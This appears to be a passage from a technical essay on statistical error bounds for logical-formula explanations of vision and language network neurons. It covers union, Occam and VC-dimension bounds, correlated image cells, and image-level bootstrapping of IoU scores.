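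The second simulation added selection. Each run had 1,000 concepts, with frequencies between one in 10,000 and one in ten. Yan and colleagues drew each concept's overlap with the neuron at random, from zero up to the largest value its frequency allowed. They then picked the concept with the highest sample similarity and recorded how far its true similarity fell below the highest true similarity in the set. Over 1,000 runs per setting, the 95% level of this shortfall shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the size of the probing dataset, as the theory predicts.

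This supports the predicted effect of sample size, but it's a fairly weak test of the rest. The number of concepts stayed at 1,000, so the simulation doesn't test how the error grows with the size of the class. The best concept in each run would nearly always have had a true IoU above one half, so the typical selected concept matched its neuron far better than real formulas do. The inputs were also independent by construction. Finally, the simulation recorded how far the selected concept fell short of the best one, as in the corollary, while the inflation of a published score is the gap between the selected concept's score on the sample and its true score.

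### The error in the vision experiment

The example below uses Broden's 1,198 concepts, 95% confidence and 10,000 independent locations in the union. The figure of 10,000 is an assumption, a plausible order of magnitude for a large set of photographs. The last column solves the formula for the number of independent locations that would reduce the error to 0.02.

| Maximum length | Formulas in the class | Largest error in IoU | Locations needed for 0.02 |
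|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 × 10³ | 0.023 | 13,500 |
| 3 | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 0.037 | 34,000 |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10¹⁷ | 0.047 | 54,000 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10³⁵ | 0.065 | 106,000 |

The number of formulas grows by 32 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last, while the error less than triples. Even so, the errors are large compared with the scores. The mean IoU that Mu and Andreas report rose by 0.040 between length one and length ten, and the possible error at length ten is 0.065, so on this bound alone the whole rise could be inflation. The corollary rules out almost nothing, because it only places the winner's population IoU within 0.13 of the best formula's, and the mean score at length ten is 0.099.

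Counting only the formulas that the beam search scored would understate the possible error. La Rosa and Gilpin's beam search scored 53,775 formulas per neuron, and the same calculation with that count gives an error of 0.027. No theorem supports that figure, because the search used the images to choose which formulas to score.

The 95% confidence applies to each neuron separately. To cover all 512 neurons in the layer at once, we multiply the number of formulas by 512, which raises the error at length ten only from 0.065 to 0.067. Removing duplicate formulas lowers the error, but also only slightly. Even if every formula had 3.6 million rearrangements, which is impossible, the error would fall only to 0.059.

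### Short formulas from a long search

The table treats all formulas in a class alike, so a search that allows ten concepts but returns three would get the ten-concept error of 0.065. A refinement known as an Occam bound avoids this. The union bound doesn't require every formula to get an equal share of the permitted failure probability. Give each formula a weight $w(F)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let its share be $w(F)\,\delta$. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show, the error for each formula then becomes

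$$\varepsilon_F = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/w(F)) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2u}}$$

Suppose each of the ten formula lengths gets a tenth of the total weight, divided equally among the formulas of exactly that length. With 10,000 locations, a three-concept formula then has an error of at most 0.038, barely more than if the search had stopped at three concepts. A ten-concept formula has an error of at most 0.066.

The name refers to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable, but the weights don't have to favor short formulas. Any system of weights works if it is fixed before anyone sees the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David call the choice of a description language "a weak form of committing to a hypothesis". After finding "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", a researcher could define it as a new concept, "open water", with a length of one. This wouldn't reduce the error, because the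 researcher based the definition on the images. The shorter length would count if "open water" had been in the list of concepts from the start.

### Fewer data in the language experiment

The errors are much larger for the network that compared pairs of sentences. The smallest possible union has 500 members, because Mu and Andreas dropped neurons active on fewer pairs than that. For a union of that size and roughly 4,100 concepts, the error is about 0.11 for single concepts and 0.22 for formulas of up to five concepts. (The extra operator for words of similar meaning roughly doubles the number of building blocks and raises the second figure to about 0.23.)

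Several published scores are smaller than that. One five-concept formula, for a neuron that responds when "man" appears in the premise but not in the hypothesis, has an IoU of 0.123. Another, for a neuron that responds to high vocabulary overlap, has an IoU of 0.118. Both neurons may well be active on more than 500 pairs, which would reduce the error. But even if a union contained all 10,000 pairs, the five-concept error would still be 0.05. So for this experiment, the bound gives little reason to trust differences of a few hundredths between formulas.

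The uncertainty concerns the score more than the broad description, which for some neurons also has support from the edited sentences.

### A smaller error for small scores

Hoeffding's inequality assumes only that each location is a hit or a miss, so its bound has to cover the most variable case, a population IoU of 0.5. With 10,000 locations, the standard error is 0.005 in that case but only 0.003 at a population IoU of 0.1. Most formulas in the vision experiment have scores closer to 0.1, so the bound is looser than necessary for them.

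Bernstein's inequality takes the variance into account. A hit-or-miss observation with hit probability $\mu$ has variance $\mu(1-\mu)$. Applying the inequality in both directions and combining it with the union bound gives

$$P(\text{some } F \text{ of population IoU } \mu \text{ is off by more than } \varepsilon) \leq 2N \exp\!\left(-\frac{u\varepsilon^2}{2\mu(1-\mu) + 2\varepsilon/3}\right)$$

Write $L$ for $\ln(2N/\delta)$. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving the resulting quadratic equation gives

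$$\varepsilon = \frac{L}{3u} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{L}{3u}\right)^2 + \frac{2\mu(1-\mu)L}{u}}$$

With 10,000 locations and a population IoU of 0.1, the largest error is about 0.014 for formulas of length one, 0.023 for length three, 0.029 for length five and 0.042 for length ten. The length-ten error is smaller than the 0.065 given by Hoeffding's inequality, but still slightly larger than the reported gain of 0.040.

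In practice we know the sample IoU and have to bound the population IoU from it. For a neuron whose ten-concept formula has the average winning score of 0.099, the bound with 10,000 independent locations puts the population IoU at about 0.064 or higher, so the score is inflated by at most 0.035. That lower limit is just above 0.059, the mean sample score of single concepts, so the bound narrowly rules out that the formula's population IoU is 0.059 or lower. With 7,000 independent locations, the limit drops to about 0.058, and the conclusion no longer holds. We shouldn't rely much on a result this narrow while the number of independent locations is an assumption.

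The improvement is smaller in the language experiment. For a five-concept formula with a population IoU of 0.12 and a union of 500, Bernstein's inequality reduces the error from 0.22 to 0.18. With so few observations, the terms in $L/3u$, which don't depend on the variance, make up a larger part of the total.

### Why a high ceiling is not evidence of overfitting

The error of up to 0.065 at length ten is calculated from four numbers: the number of concepts, the maximum formula length, the number of locations and the confidence level. The calculation uses no data from any neuron, so the result would be the same for a neuron that really responds to ten kinds of sports field and for one that fires at random. The table therefore doesn't show that long formulas overfit.

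The union bound is also looser than it needs to be when candidates resemble one another, because it adds up their chances of failure as though no two formulas ever failed on the same dataset. If a search considers a thousand copies of "water" under different names, choosing among them creates no selection bias, and with 10,000 locations the error of their shared score is at most 0.014. The union bound counts a thousand candidates and gives 0.023. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) calls the union bound "quite crude" when several candidates have very similar losses.

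Real formulas overlap less than copies would, but all $10^{35}$ of them combine the same 1,198 concept masks, so many of their scores rise and fall together. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound, which they describe as general for any concept set, does not use the relations between concepts, so a better bound may exist for particular sets.

If the formulas were independent and equally good, the winner's inflation could come close to the bound. For $10^{35}$ such formulas with a population IoU of 0.1 and normally distributed errors, extreme-value theory gives an approximate average inflation of nearly 0.04, compared with the bound of 0.042 from Bernstein's inequality. The bound is large because it has to cover this case as well as cases where the inflation is small. How close a real search comes to the bound depends on how many truly different patterns its formulas can produce on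 the images.

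## Does the VC dimension give a smaller bound?

The union bound counts formulas, but many formulas produce the same yes/no pattern on a given set of image locations, so counting patterns instead could give a smaller bound. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the standard tool for this.

A class of formulas *shatters* a set of locations if, for every way of marking each location yes or no, some formula in the class gives exactly those answers. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If a class shatters a set of 20 locations, then for any neuron, even one that fires at random, some formula in the class matches it perfectly on those 20, so a perfect match there is not evidence that the formula describes the neuron.

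Take two concepts, "water" and "blue", and formulas of at most two concepts. Six different formulas are possible:

| Formula | Muddy river | Blue sky | Blue lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | yes | no | yes |
| blue | no | yes | yes |
| water OR blue | yes | yes | yes |
| water AND blue | no | no | yes |
| water AND NOT blue | yes | no | no |
| blue AND NOT water | no | yes | no |

The river and sky columns contain all four combinations of answers, so the class shatters that pair. It doesn't shatter all three locations, because no formula is false at all three, and none is true at the river and the sky but false at the lake. A location with neither label can't be in a shattered set, since every formula is false there. The VC dimension is therefore 2.

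### From shattering to an error bound

A class can't produce every pattern on a set larger than its VC dimension, but it might still produce nearly all of them. Sauer's lemma rules this out. In the form that Siebes proves in the lecture slides *Examples of the VC Dimension*, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d}\binom{m}{i} < \left(\frac{em}{d}\right)^d$$

patterns on $m$ locations, where the right-hand form needs $m \geq d$. With a VC dimension of 2, for example, a class produces at most 5,051 patterns on 100 locations, out of about $10^{30}$ conceivable ones.

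The classical uniform convergence bound puts this number in place of the number of formulas. Write $\tau(m)$ for the largest number of patterns the class can produce on $m$ locations. For $u$ independent locations,

$$P(\text{some } F \text{ is off by more than } \varepsilon) \leq 4\,\tau(2u)\,e^{-u\varepsilon^2/8}$$

The $2u$ appears because the proof compares each formula's scores on the sample with its scores on a hypothetical second sample of the same size. Only the patterns the formulas produce on those $2u$ locations matter, so the bound works even for an infinite class. Up to a constant, the error is $\sqrt{d \log u / u}$, as in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025).

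A sharper theorem removes the logarithm. Riondato and Upfal (2011), in *Efficient Discovery of Association Rules and Frequent Itemsets through Sampling*, use a version that contains an unspecified constant, and they cite experiments that put the constant at no more than 0.5. With that value, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{2u}}$$

This is almost the same as the counting bound, with $d$ in place of $\ln N$. The VC dimension therefore gives a smaller bound only if it is below the natural logarithm of the number of formulas, or very slightly above it.

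These theorems apply to shares with a fixed denominator, such as the share of a neuron's mask that a formula covers. The denominator of IoU changes with the formula, so applying the theorems to IoU takes extra steps. The errors below are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they aren't exact limits for IoU.

### How large is the VC dimension of neuron formulas?

Shattering $d$ locations takes $2^d$ different formulas, so the VC dimension of a class of $N$ formulas is at most $\log_2 N$. For the 1,198 concepts of Broden, this bound is 33 for formulas of up to three concepts and 116 for formulas of up to ten. The true value can be much lower. Siebes gives the example of a rule that accepts a number when it passes a threshold. A class with a million thresholds has a VC dimension of only 1, because no threshold can accept the smaller of two numbers and reject the larger.

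Logical formulas turn out not to be like thresholds. Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, showed that formulas joining $k$ out of $c$ concepts by OR have a VC dimension of at least

$$k\left\lfloor \log_2 \frac{c}{k} \right\rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The proof constructs a set that these formulas shatter. With eight concepts and formulas of length two, split the concepts into two groups of four and take four locations. At the first two locations, the four concepts of group one show the four possible patterns (neither, only the first, only the second, both), and no concept of group two is present. At the other two locations, the groups swap roles. Any pattern on the four locations is then the OR of one concept from each group.

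With 1,198 concepts, Littlestone's formula gives 24 at length three and 60 at length ten. Also allowing AND and AND NOT cannot lower these numbers. The table compares the resulting errors for 10,000 independent locations and 95% confidence.

| Maximum length | VC dimension | Error from counting formulas | Error from the sharper VC theorem | Error from Sauer's lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 to 33 | 0.037 | 0.037 to 0.042 | at least 0.39 |
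| 10 | 60 to 116 | 0.065 | 0.056 to 0.077 | at least 0.57 |

At best, using the VC dimension lowers the error bound for formulas of length ten from 0.065 to 0.056, and it may well raise the bound. The classical bound is much larger because, for a VC dimension of 60, Sauer's lemma allows up to $10^{159}$ patterns on 10,000 locations, although the class contains only about $10^{35}$ formulas.

A proof can't give a much smaller bound without using some information about the data. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that, for the worst-case source of data, any learning method needs a number of examples at least proportional to the VC dimension. For a fixed formula length, worst-case analysis can therefore improve on counting formulas only by a constant factor.

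### Formulas of unlimited length

The VC dimension is more useful when formulas can be very long. In *Exact VC-Dimension of Boolean Monomials*, Natschläger and Schmitt proved that monomials over $c$ concepts have a VC dimension of exactly $c$, for any $c$ of at least two. A monomial joins any number of concepts or their negations by AND. Counting the monomials gives a larger upper limit of about $1.58c$, because each concept can appear plainly, appear negated or be absent.

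Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose monomials could shatter $c + 1$ locations. Then for each location, some monomial would be false there and true at all the others, so it would contain a term that is false there. That makes $c + 1$ terms from only $c$ concepts, so two of the terms must use the same concept. If the two terms are identical, each of their monomials is false at two locations instead of one. If they are opposites, one of them is false at any third location, where its monomial should be true. The same result holds for formulas that use only OR.

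Mixing AND and OR freely is another matter. Siebes shows that with ten concepts, formulas that combine the two in any arrangement have a VC dimension of 252. But beam search builds its formulas from left to right and uses each concept once, and this restriction turns out to be strong. Any such formula amounts to a weighted sum with a cutoff. For example, "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" is true exactly when

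$$\text{water} + \text{river} - 2\,\text{blue} > 0.5$$

with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each further concept needs only a weight large enough to override the earlier ones, plus a higher cutoff if it joins by AND. Rules of this kind on $c$ concepts have a VC dimension of at most $c + 1$. For ten concepts that is 11, while counting the left-to-right formulas gives a limit of 36.

For Broden, the same argument gives a limit of 1,199 for formulas of any length. Counting gives a lower limit for formulas of up to about a hundred concepts, so this argument doesn't help with formulas short enough to be worth reading.

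### Concepts that never overlap

Littlestone's construction needs locations with many labels. At length ten, each group has 64 concepts, and every location in the shattered set has 32 of them. No pixel in a photograph has that many labels. How does the VC dimension change if we consider only the labels that pixels really have?

The effect is largest when every pixel has at most one label, because only OR then produces useful formulas. With three such concepts, "bed", "lamp" and "road", the general formula for the class size gives 75 logical formulas of up to three concepts. These produce only eight masks: three for the single concepts, three for the pairs joined by OR, one for all three joined by OR, and the empty mask that AND gives.

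La Rosa and Gilpin tested their exact search on two datasets like this. Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, has 25 concepts, so its 126,025 formulas of up to three concepts have at most 2,626 different masks. The version of ADE20K with 847 concepts has about $3.6 \times 10^{33}$ formulas of up to ten concepts and at most $5 \times 10^{22}$ different masks. For ADE20K, counting masks instead of formulas lowers the error bound with 10,000 locations from 0.064 to 0.053.

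The VC dimension gives a much smaller bound than either count. A formula needs at least $d$ concepts to be true at $d$ locations with different labels, and no formula can separate two locations with the same label. So the VC dimension equals the maximum formula length, which is ten, and the sharper theorem bounds the error at 0.025. This bound relies on a constant known only from experiments, but even if the constant were twice as large, the bound would be 0.036.

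Most of this advantage disappears when labels overlap. If each location can have up to eight labels, Littlestone's construction still works with ten groups of 16 concepts, and formulas of length ten shatter 40 locations. Broden's labels often overlap, so its VC dimension may be closer to this case than to the disjoint one.

Even in Broden, though, many pairs of concepts never occur together. La Rosa and Gilpin describe a neuron for which beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU. The two formulas differ only on ball pits in dining rooms, and the dataset has none, because "ball pit" and "dining room" are both scene labels and never occur together. Both formulas therefore give the same mask, which the union bound counts twice.

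If the annotation scheme allows only one label per pixel, such an exclusion will hold in every future image, and we can count masks before seeing any data. But if two concepts merely happen not to overlap in the photographs we have, they may overlap in new ones, so a bound that uses this exclusion has to account for having learned it from the sample.

### A worked case from shopping baskets

The search for formulas closely resembles a problem in data mining. An analyst searches a shop's purchase records for itemsets, or groups of items, that customers often buy together. An itemset is a formula that uses only AND. Riondato and Upfal point out that the union bound greatly overestimates the chance of error here because it covers every possible itemset, including the many that no customer bought together.

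They bound the VC dimension by what they call the d-index, the largest $d$ for which the dataset has at least $d$ different baskets of at least $d$ items each, none contained in another. For the four baskets {a, b, c, d}, {a, b}, {a, c} and {d}, the d-index is 2. The VC dimension is also 2, since itemsets shatter the middle two baskets: {a} is in both, {a, b} is in only the first, {a, c} is in only the second, and {d} is in neither.

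The proof uses two facts. First, if one basket contains another, every itemset in the smaller one is also in the larger one, so no shattered set includes both. Second, if itemsets shatter $\ell$ baskets, each basket must contain at least $2^{\ell-1}$ different itemsets, one for every subset of the baskets that includes it. A basket of $d$ items has only $2^d - 1$ itemsets, which is too few when $\ell > d$.

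For neurons, each image location is a basket, and the labels there are its items. If no location can have more than six labels, formulas that use only AND have a VC dimension of at most six, regardless of the number of concepts or the length of the formulas. For AND formulas of up to ten Broden concepts, counting the formulas only limits the VC dimension to about 80.

The argument doesn't extend to the other connectives. To handle AND NOT, we would have to add items such as "not blue", and then every location would have more than a thousand items. OR has the same problem, because "water OR river" is the negation of "not water AND not river". Many of the formulas found for neurons consist mainly of ORs, so this result covers few of them.

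### Measuring the class on the data at hand

Rademacher complexity avoids the worst case by using the actual sample. Give each of the $u$ locations a random sign $\sigma_i$, either +1 or −1 with equal probability, and find the formula whose mask best picks out the plus signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is that formula's average result over all possible signs:

$$\hat{R} = E_\sigma\left[\max_F \frac{1}{u}\sum_{i=1}^{u} \sigma_i F(x_i)\right]$$

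where $F(x_i)$ is 1 if the formula is true at location $i$ and 0 otherwise. It measures how well the class can fit pure noise on these particular images. Formulas with identical masks count once, and formulas with similar masks add little. On average over samples, the most overstated formula in the class has a score at most $2\hat{R}$ too high.

The simplest way to limit $\hat{R}$ is Massart's lemma. If the class produces $K$ different masks on the sample, and no mask covers more than a share $q$ of the locations, then

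$$\hat{R} \leq \sqrt{\frac{2q\ln K}{u}}$$

The proof uses the same argument that bounded the largest of $m$ errors by $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln m}$. The lemma gives a smaller bound when masks are duplicated or concepts are rare, but it ignores the similarity between masks that aren't identical. Pellegrina, Cousins and colleagues (2020), in *MCRapper*, call it "often very loose". Bounding $\hat{R}$ through the VC dimension also loses the benefit of using the data, as *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) notes.

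Pellegrina and colleagues instead estimate $\hat{R}$ by simulation. They draw a set of random signs, find the best pattern for it, and average over several draws. Finding the best pattern is the hard step. Their program can discard large families of itemsets without checking them, because adding an item to an itemset can only shrink the set of baskets containing it. Adding a concept by OR enlarges a formula's mask, so this rule wouldn't work unchanged for neurons. The exact search of La Rosa and Gilpin also discards families of formulas, by bounding the IoU that any extension could reach, and a similar search could probably be done for random signs.

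When concepts are disjoint, the calculation is easy because the best formula joins the concepts with the highest positive totals by OR. If the 847 concepts of ADE20K were equally common, each would cover about 12 of the 10,000 locations. The ten highest totals would average about 9, giving an $\hat{R}$ of about 0.009. The theorem of Pellegrina and colleagues would then limit the error to about 0.037 with 95% confidence, or 0.044 if we estimated $\hat{R}$ from 100 draws, compared with 0.053 from counting masks. Real concepts vary widely in frequency, so the figure for the real dataset could be quite different.

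Nobody appears to have published a VC dimension or a Rademacher complexity for the formulas used to explain neurons. The closest theory, by Yan and colleagues, uses the union bound.

### When counting is not enough

Counting fails if the search can adjust a number continuously. Mu and Andreas fix the neuron's threshold before the search begins. If a researcher instead tuned the threshold to maximize IoU, the class would include infinitely many combinations of threshold and formula, and the union bound would be infinite.

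The number of patterns stays small, however. On 10,000 locations, moving a threshold produces at most 10,001 different masks, which adds 9.2 to the logarithm of the count, slightly more than the 8.2 for one extra concept. Tuning both ends of an activation range adds about 17.7, roughly as much as two concepts. The increase is much larger if every concept has its own adjustable threshold, such as the confidence at which a program labels a pixel "water". Ten such thresholds would raise the error bound at length ten from 0.065 to about 0.094, and the larger constants in bounds of this type would raise it further.

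Concepts that a user can make up are harder to deal with. In the open-vocabulary method of La Rosa and Gilpin, the user types a list of concepts, and a segmentation model called CAT-Seg assigns each pixel to the best-fitting concept on the list, so masks from the same list never overlap. But a user can supply several lists, such as one for objects and one for colours, and masks from different lists can overlap.

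La Rosa and Gilpin compared these masks with human annotations on 512 neurons of a ResNet-18, using the same concept names for both. For the highest range of activations, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the model's masks and 0.070 with the human ones. For the lowest range, the means were 0.212 and 0.219. So the automatic masks seem to work about as well as the human ones by this score.

The difficulty arises because users can revise the list after seeing the explanations. The formula class must then include formulas built from any list they might have typed. This class is finite because text is discrete, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words already gives about $10^{14}$ three-word phrases. Allowing any of these phrases as a concept raises the error for formulas of up to three concepts from 0.037 to 0.072. Even that is too low, because a concept's mask depends on the rest of the list. For example,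 adding "river" may remove pixels from the mask for "water". If we count whole lists of 100 phrases, the error is 0.38.

Here the VC dimension has an advantage, since it depends on the segmentation model and not on the size of the dictionary. Suppose a simple model computes 512 features for each pixel and applies a cutoff to their weighted sum, where the phrase determines the weights. Its masks for single concepts would have a VC dimension of at most 513, no matter how many phrases exist. But the error with 10,000 locations would still be 0.16, and CAT-Seg is much more complicated. Settling the lists before looking at any explanation is far more effective, because the class is then small enough to count.

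## How many independent observations does a set of images hold?

The bounds so far assumed 10,000 independent locations in the union of neuron and formula. This number affects the bounds far more than the size of the formula class, which enters only through a logarithm. Yan and colleagues advise users to collect data until the union is large enough. But if the union is measured in pixels, storing the concept labels at twice the width and height would quadruple it without adding any photographs.

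### Pixels and cells

ResNet-18 halves the width and height of an image five times, so a photograph of 224×224 pixels reaches the last convolutional layer as a grid of 7×7 cells, with one activation per neuron in each cell. CSAILVision, the code repository for Network Dissection, offers Broden at this image size, with concept labels of 112×112 pixels. The procedure therefore interpolates 49 activations to 12,544 pixels. Each pixel's value depends on at most four nearby cells, so the extra pixels add no information about the neuron. Counting every pixel as an independent observation inflates the sample size 256-fold and shrinks the claimed error 16-fold.

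The number of photographs is also slightly uncertain. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) counts 19,733 images in Broden's ADE20K portion, fewer than the 22,210 that Makinwa and colleagues give for the dataset. The table uses the smaller number. It assumes that the formula's mask is as large as the neuron's and that their IoU is 0.1, so the union is 2/1.1 times the size of one mask. The last column repeats the earlier Hoeffding bound for formulas of up to ten concepts.

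| Unit counted | In the dataset | In the neuron's mask | In the union | Largest error in IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 248 million | 1.24 million | 2.25 million | 0.004 |
| Cells | 967,000 | 4,800 | 8,800 | 0.069 |

The published rise in mean IoU from 0.059 to 0.099 is smaller than the possible error if we count cells, though it looks ten times larger than that error if we count pixels. With 22,210 images, the union would hold about 9,900 cells, so 10,000 was a fair guess.

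The factor of 256 is a little too large, because concept labels can change within a cell, for example where a shoreline crosses it. But the neuron still produces only 49 numbers per photograph.

### Cells in the same photograph

Cells aren't independent either. A lake usually covers several neighbouring cells, and each cell in the last layer of ResNet-18 responds to a region that can include most of the photograph. If the neuron fires on one part of a lake, it will probably fire on the next part too.

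Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household. Suppose each photograph contributes $m$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two from the same photograph have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$, so the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of observations by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information.

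Suppose the 8,800 cells of the union come from 880 photographs with ten cells each, and the correlation is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, which leaves about 2,400 independent observations. The standard error of an IoU of 0.1 is about 0.006, compared with 0.003 for independent cells and 0.0002 for independent pixels. With a standard error of 0.006, the earlier estimate for a billion tied, independent candidates gives a selection bias of up to 0.04, as large as the whole rise in mean IoU.

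I made up the correlation of 0.3, but a much smaller one would already matter. If the union held 10,000 independent locations, the Bernstein bound would put the population IoU of an average ten-concept formula just above 0.059, the mean for single concepts. The bound stays above that mean only if there are at least about 7,300 independent locations. With ten cells per photograph, any correlation above roughly 0.02 reduces the effective number below 7,300.

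The effective number falls further when photographs contribute unequal numbers of cells. If half of the 880 photographs contributed one cell each and the other half 19 each, the average would still be ten, but most cells would come from the crowded photographs. The formula then uses $\sum m_j^2 / \sum m_j$ in place of $m$, where $m_j$ is the number of cells from photograph $j$. In this example, that ratio is 18.1, the design effect is 6.1, and the effective number is about 1,400.

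The language experiment has a milder version of the problem. Each sentence pair gives one activation, so no activation is stretched over several observations, but the corpus's writers wrote three hypotheses for each premise. Concepts about the premise therefore take the same value in all three pairs. If the correlation within a trio were 0.5, the 10,000 pairs would be equivalent to 5,000 independent ones.

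### The photograph as the unit

Nobody has to estimate $\rho$ if the calculation treats whole photographs as the observations. Correlation within a photograph then does no harm, as long as the photographs themselves are independent draws. (Several shots of the same building wouldn't be.)

IoU isn't an average over photographs, which seems to rule this out. However, both Bau and colleagues and La Rosa and Gilpin write it as a ratio of two sums over images. Let $I_j$ be the size of the intersection in photograph $j$ and $U_j$ the size of the union. Then

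$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_j I_j}{\sum_j U_j} > t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (I_j - t\,U_j) > 0$$

So the question of whether the IoU exceeds $t$ becomes a question about the sign of an ordinary average, with one number per photograph. The population IoU exceeds $t$ exactly when the expected value of $I_j - tU_j$ is positive. Here is a small example:

| Photograph | Intersection | Union | $I - 0.1\,U$ | $I - 0.2\,U$ |
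|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 30 | −3 | −6 |
| C | 9 | 50 | 4 | −1 |
| Total | 15 | 100 | 5 | −5 |

The IoU is 0.15, and the totals are positive for $t = 0.1$ and negative for $t = 0.2$, as they should be.

The same idea gives a standard error. For a sample IoU of $S$ on a reasonably large set of photographs, it is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j (I_j - S\,U_j)^2}}{\sum_j U_j}$$

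In the example this is 0.056, while treating the 100 locations as independent would give 0.036. Three photographs are far too few for the approximation, but the calculation is the same for 20,000.

Bounds for averages now apply, but the simplest one, Hoeffding's inequality, is far too loose. It uses only the range of possible values, and a match could in principle fill a whole photograph, whereas the union fills only about 0.9% of the average photograph. Even for a single formula chosen in advance, with 19,733 photographs and 95% confidence, the inequality guarantees only that the sample IoU is less than 0.96 too high, on a scale from 0 to 1.

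Bernstein's inequality does better because it uses the variance. Let $v$ be the variance of $I_j - tU_j$ and $b$ the most by which one value can exceed the expected value. Then

$$P(\text{the average is more than } \varepsilon \text{ too high}) \leq \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\varepsilon^2}{2v + 2b\varepsilon/3}\right)$$

Dividing $\varepsilon$ by the average union per photograph converts it into an error in IoU. With the variance from the example with ten cells per photograph and a correlation of 0.3, but allowing for a photograph that matches in all 49 cells, a formula named in advance has a sample IoU at most 0.021 too high, with 95% confidence. Covering every formula of up to ten concepts raises that limit to about 0.30, three times the average winning score. The increase is this large because the union bound requires a tiny failure probability for each formula, and at that level a few photographs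 with a full match can't be ruled out.

Pooling is another way to make the photograph the unit. Yan and colleagues note that many methods reduce a neuron's grid of activations to its average or maximum, which gives one number per image. Their theorem then applies unchanged, provided the concept also has one value per image. However, the score no longer reflects where in the photograph the neuron fires.

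### Resampling photographs

A bootstrap estimates the uncertainty of a score by recomputing it on random resamples of the data. For a formula fixed in advance, the image-level version runs as follows:

1. Compute $I_j$ and $U_j$ for each of the $n$ photographs.
2. Draw $n$ photographs at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Divide the sum of the drawn intersections by the sum of the drawn unions.
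4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

With the three photographs above, drawing A twice and C once gives 21/90, or 0.23. Drawing B twice and C once gives 9/110, or 0.08. Because each draw takes a whole photograph, the spread of the results reflects the correlation between cells in the same photograph. Resampling single pixels would remove that correlation and produce an interval many times too narrow.

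The procedure takes little compute because it needs only two numbers per photograph. It can also compare two formulas. Scoring "water" and "water OR river" on the same resamples gives an interval for the difference between their scores. This is more useful than two separate intervals because most of the random variation from the choice of photographs affects both scores alike.

The formula has to be fixed in advance. In the earlier example of a thousand formulas, each with a population IoU of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.005, the highest-scoring formula scored 0.116 on average. A bootstrap on the same photographs would put its IoU between about 0.106 and 0.126, which excludes the true value of 0.10. The resamples vary around the inflated score, so the bootstrap does not correct for having chosen the highest-scoring formula. Yan and colleagues instead rerun the whole search on each resample,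 which tests whether it returns the same explanation.

### Concepts that appear in few photographs

Bau and colleagues include a label in Broden if it has at least ten image samples. Scene concepts have 38 samples on average, textures 140 and objects 491. A scene label covers the entire photograph, so a scene with only ten photographs has 125,440 labelled pixels, which makes the evidence look plentiful.

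Suppose a neuron's formula has an IoU of 0.14, with about 1,190 cells in the intersection and 8,480 in the union. The search tries adding "OR canal", where "canal" is a scene with ten photographs that the formula doesn't yet cover. If the neuron happens to be on throughout three of the ten and off in the rest, the addition brings 147 new hits and 343 false alarms, and the IoU rises to 0.151. Three photographs are therefore enough to produce a gain as large as the one "river" brought to neuron 483.

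Suppose the neuron is on throughout 10% of all canal photographs, which is too few for "canal" to improve the formula in the long run. A sample of ten canal photographs would still include three or more of these by chance about 7% of the time, so a search over a hundred such concepts would find about seven misleading additions. For a concept with 491 photographs and the same 10% rate, a share of 30% would be practically impossible.

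This is compatible with the fairly small IoU errors that Yan and colleagues found for a rare concept in their simulation. The score of the whole formula may be fairly stable even when the evidence for its last concept depends on a few photographs.

The bootstrap is also unreliable here, because it only resamples the photographs already in the set. If the neuron is off in all ten canal photographs, it is off in the canal photographs of every resample, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty about canals. Yet a neuron that fires in 26% of all canal photographs would have a 5% chance of being off in all ten. It is therefore worth reporting, for each concept in a formula, how many photographs contain it and in how many of those the neuron fires on it.

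Common concepts can have the same problem if they rarely appear in the same photograph. The evidence for an AND NOT clause comes from photographs that contain both of its parts. La Rosa and Gilpin call the exclusion of ball pits in dining rooms "unverified" because the dataset has no photographs of a ball pit in a dining room.

The number of images behind a score also varies with the type of concept. Bau and colleagues compute a concept's IoU only on images that have some label of the same category, because parts of Broden lack certain kinds of label. Broden has 47 textures with 140 samples each, so at most about 6,600 images count towards a texture's score.

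### A threshold from the same photographs

The neuron's threshold also depends on the sample, because the procedure sets it so that 0.5% of locations in the probing dataset are "on". Each photograph therefore slightly affects the masks of all the others, so the values of $I_j - tU_j$ aren't strictly independent.

This effect is probably small for a whole layer's worth of data. With 967,000 cells and a design effect of 3.7, the chosen threshold would select between 0.47% and 0.53% of locations in unlimited new data. If the locations near the threshold match the formula about as often as the rest of the mask does, this variation shifts an IoU of 0.1 by at most about 0.003. The procedure also sets the threshold without using any concept, so it doesn't add the selection bias that tuning the threshold for a high IoU would.

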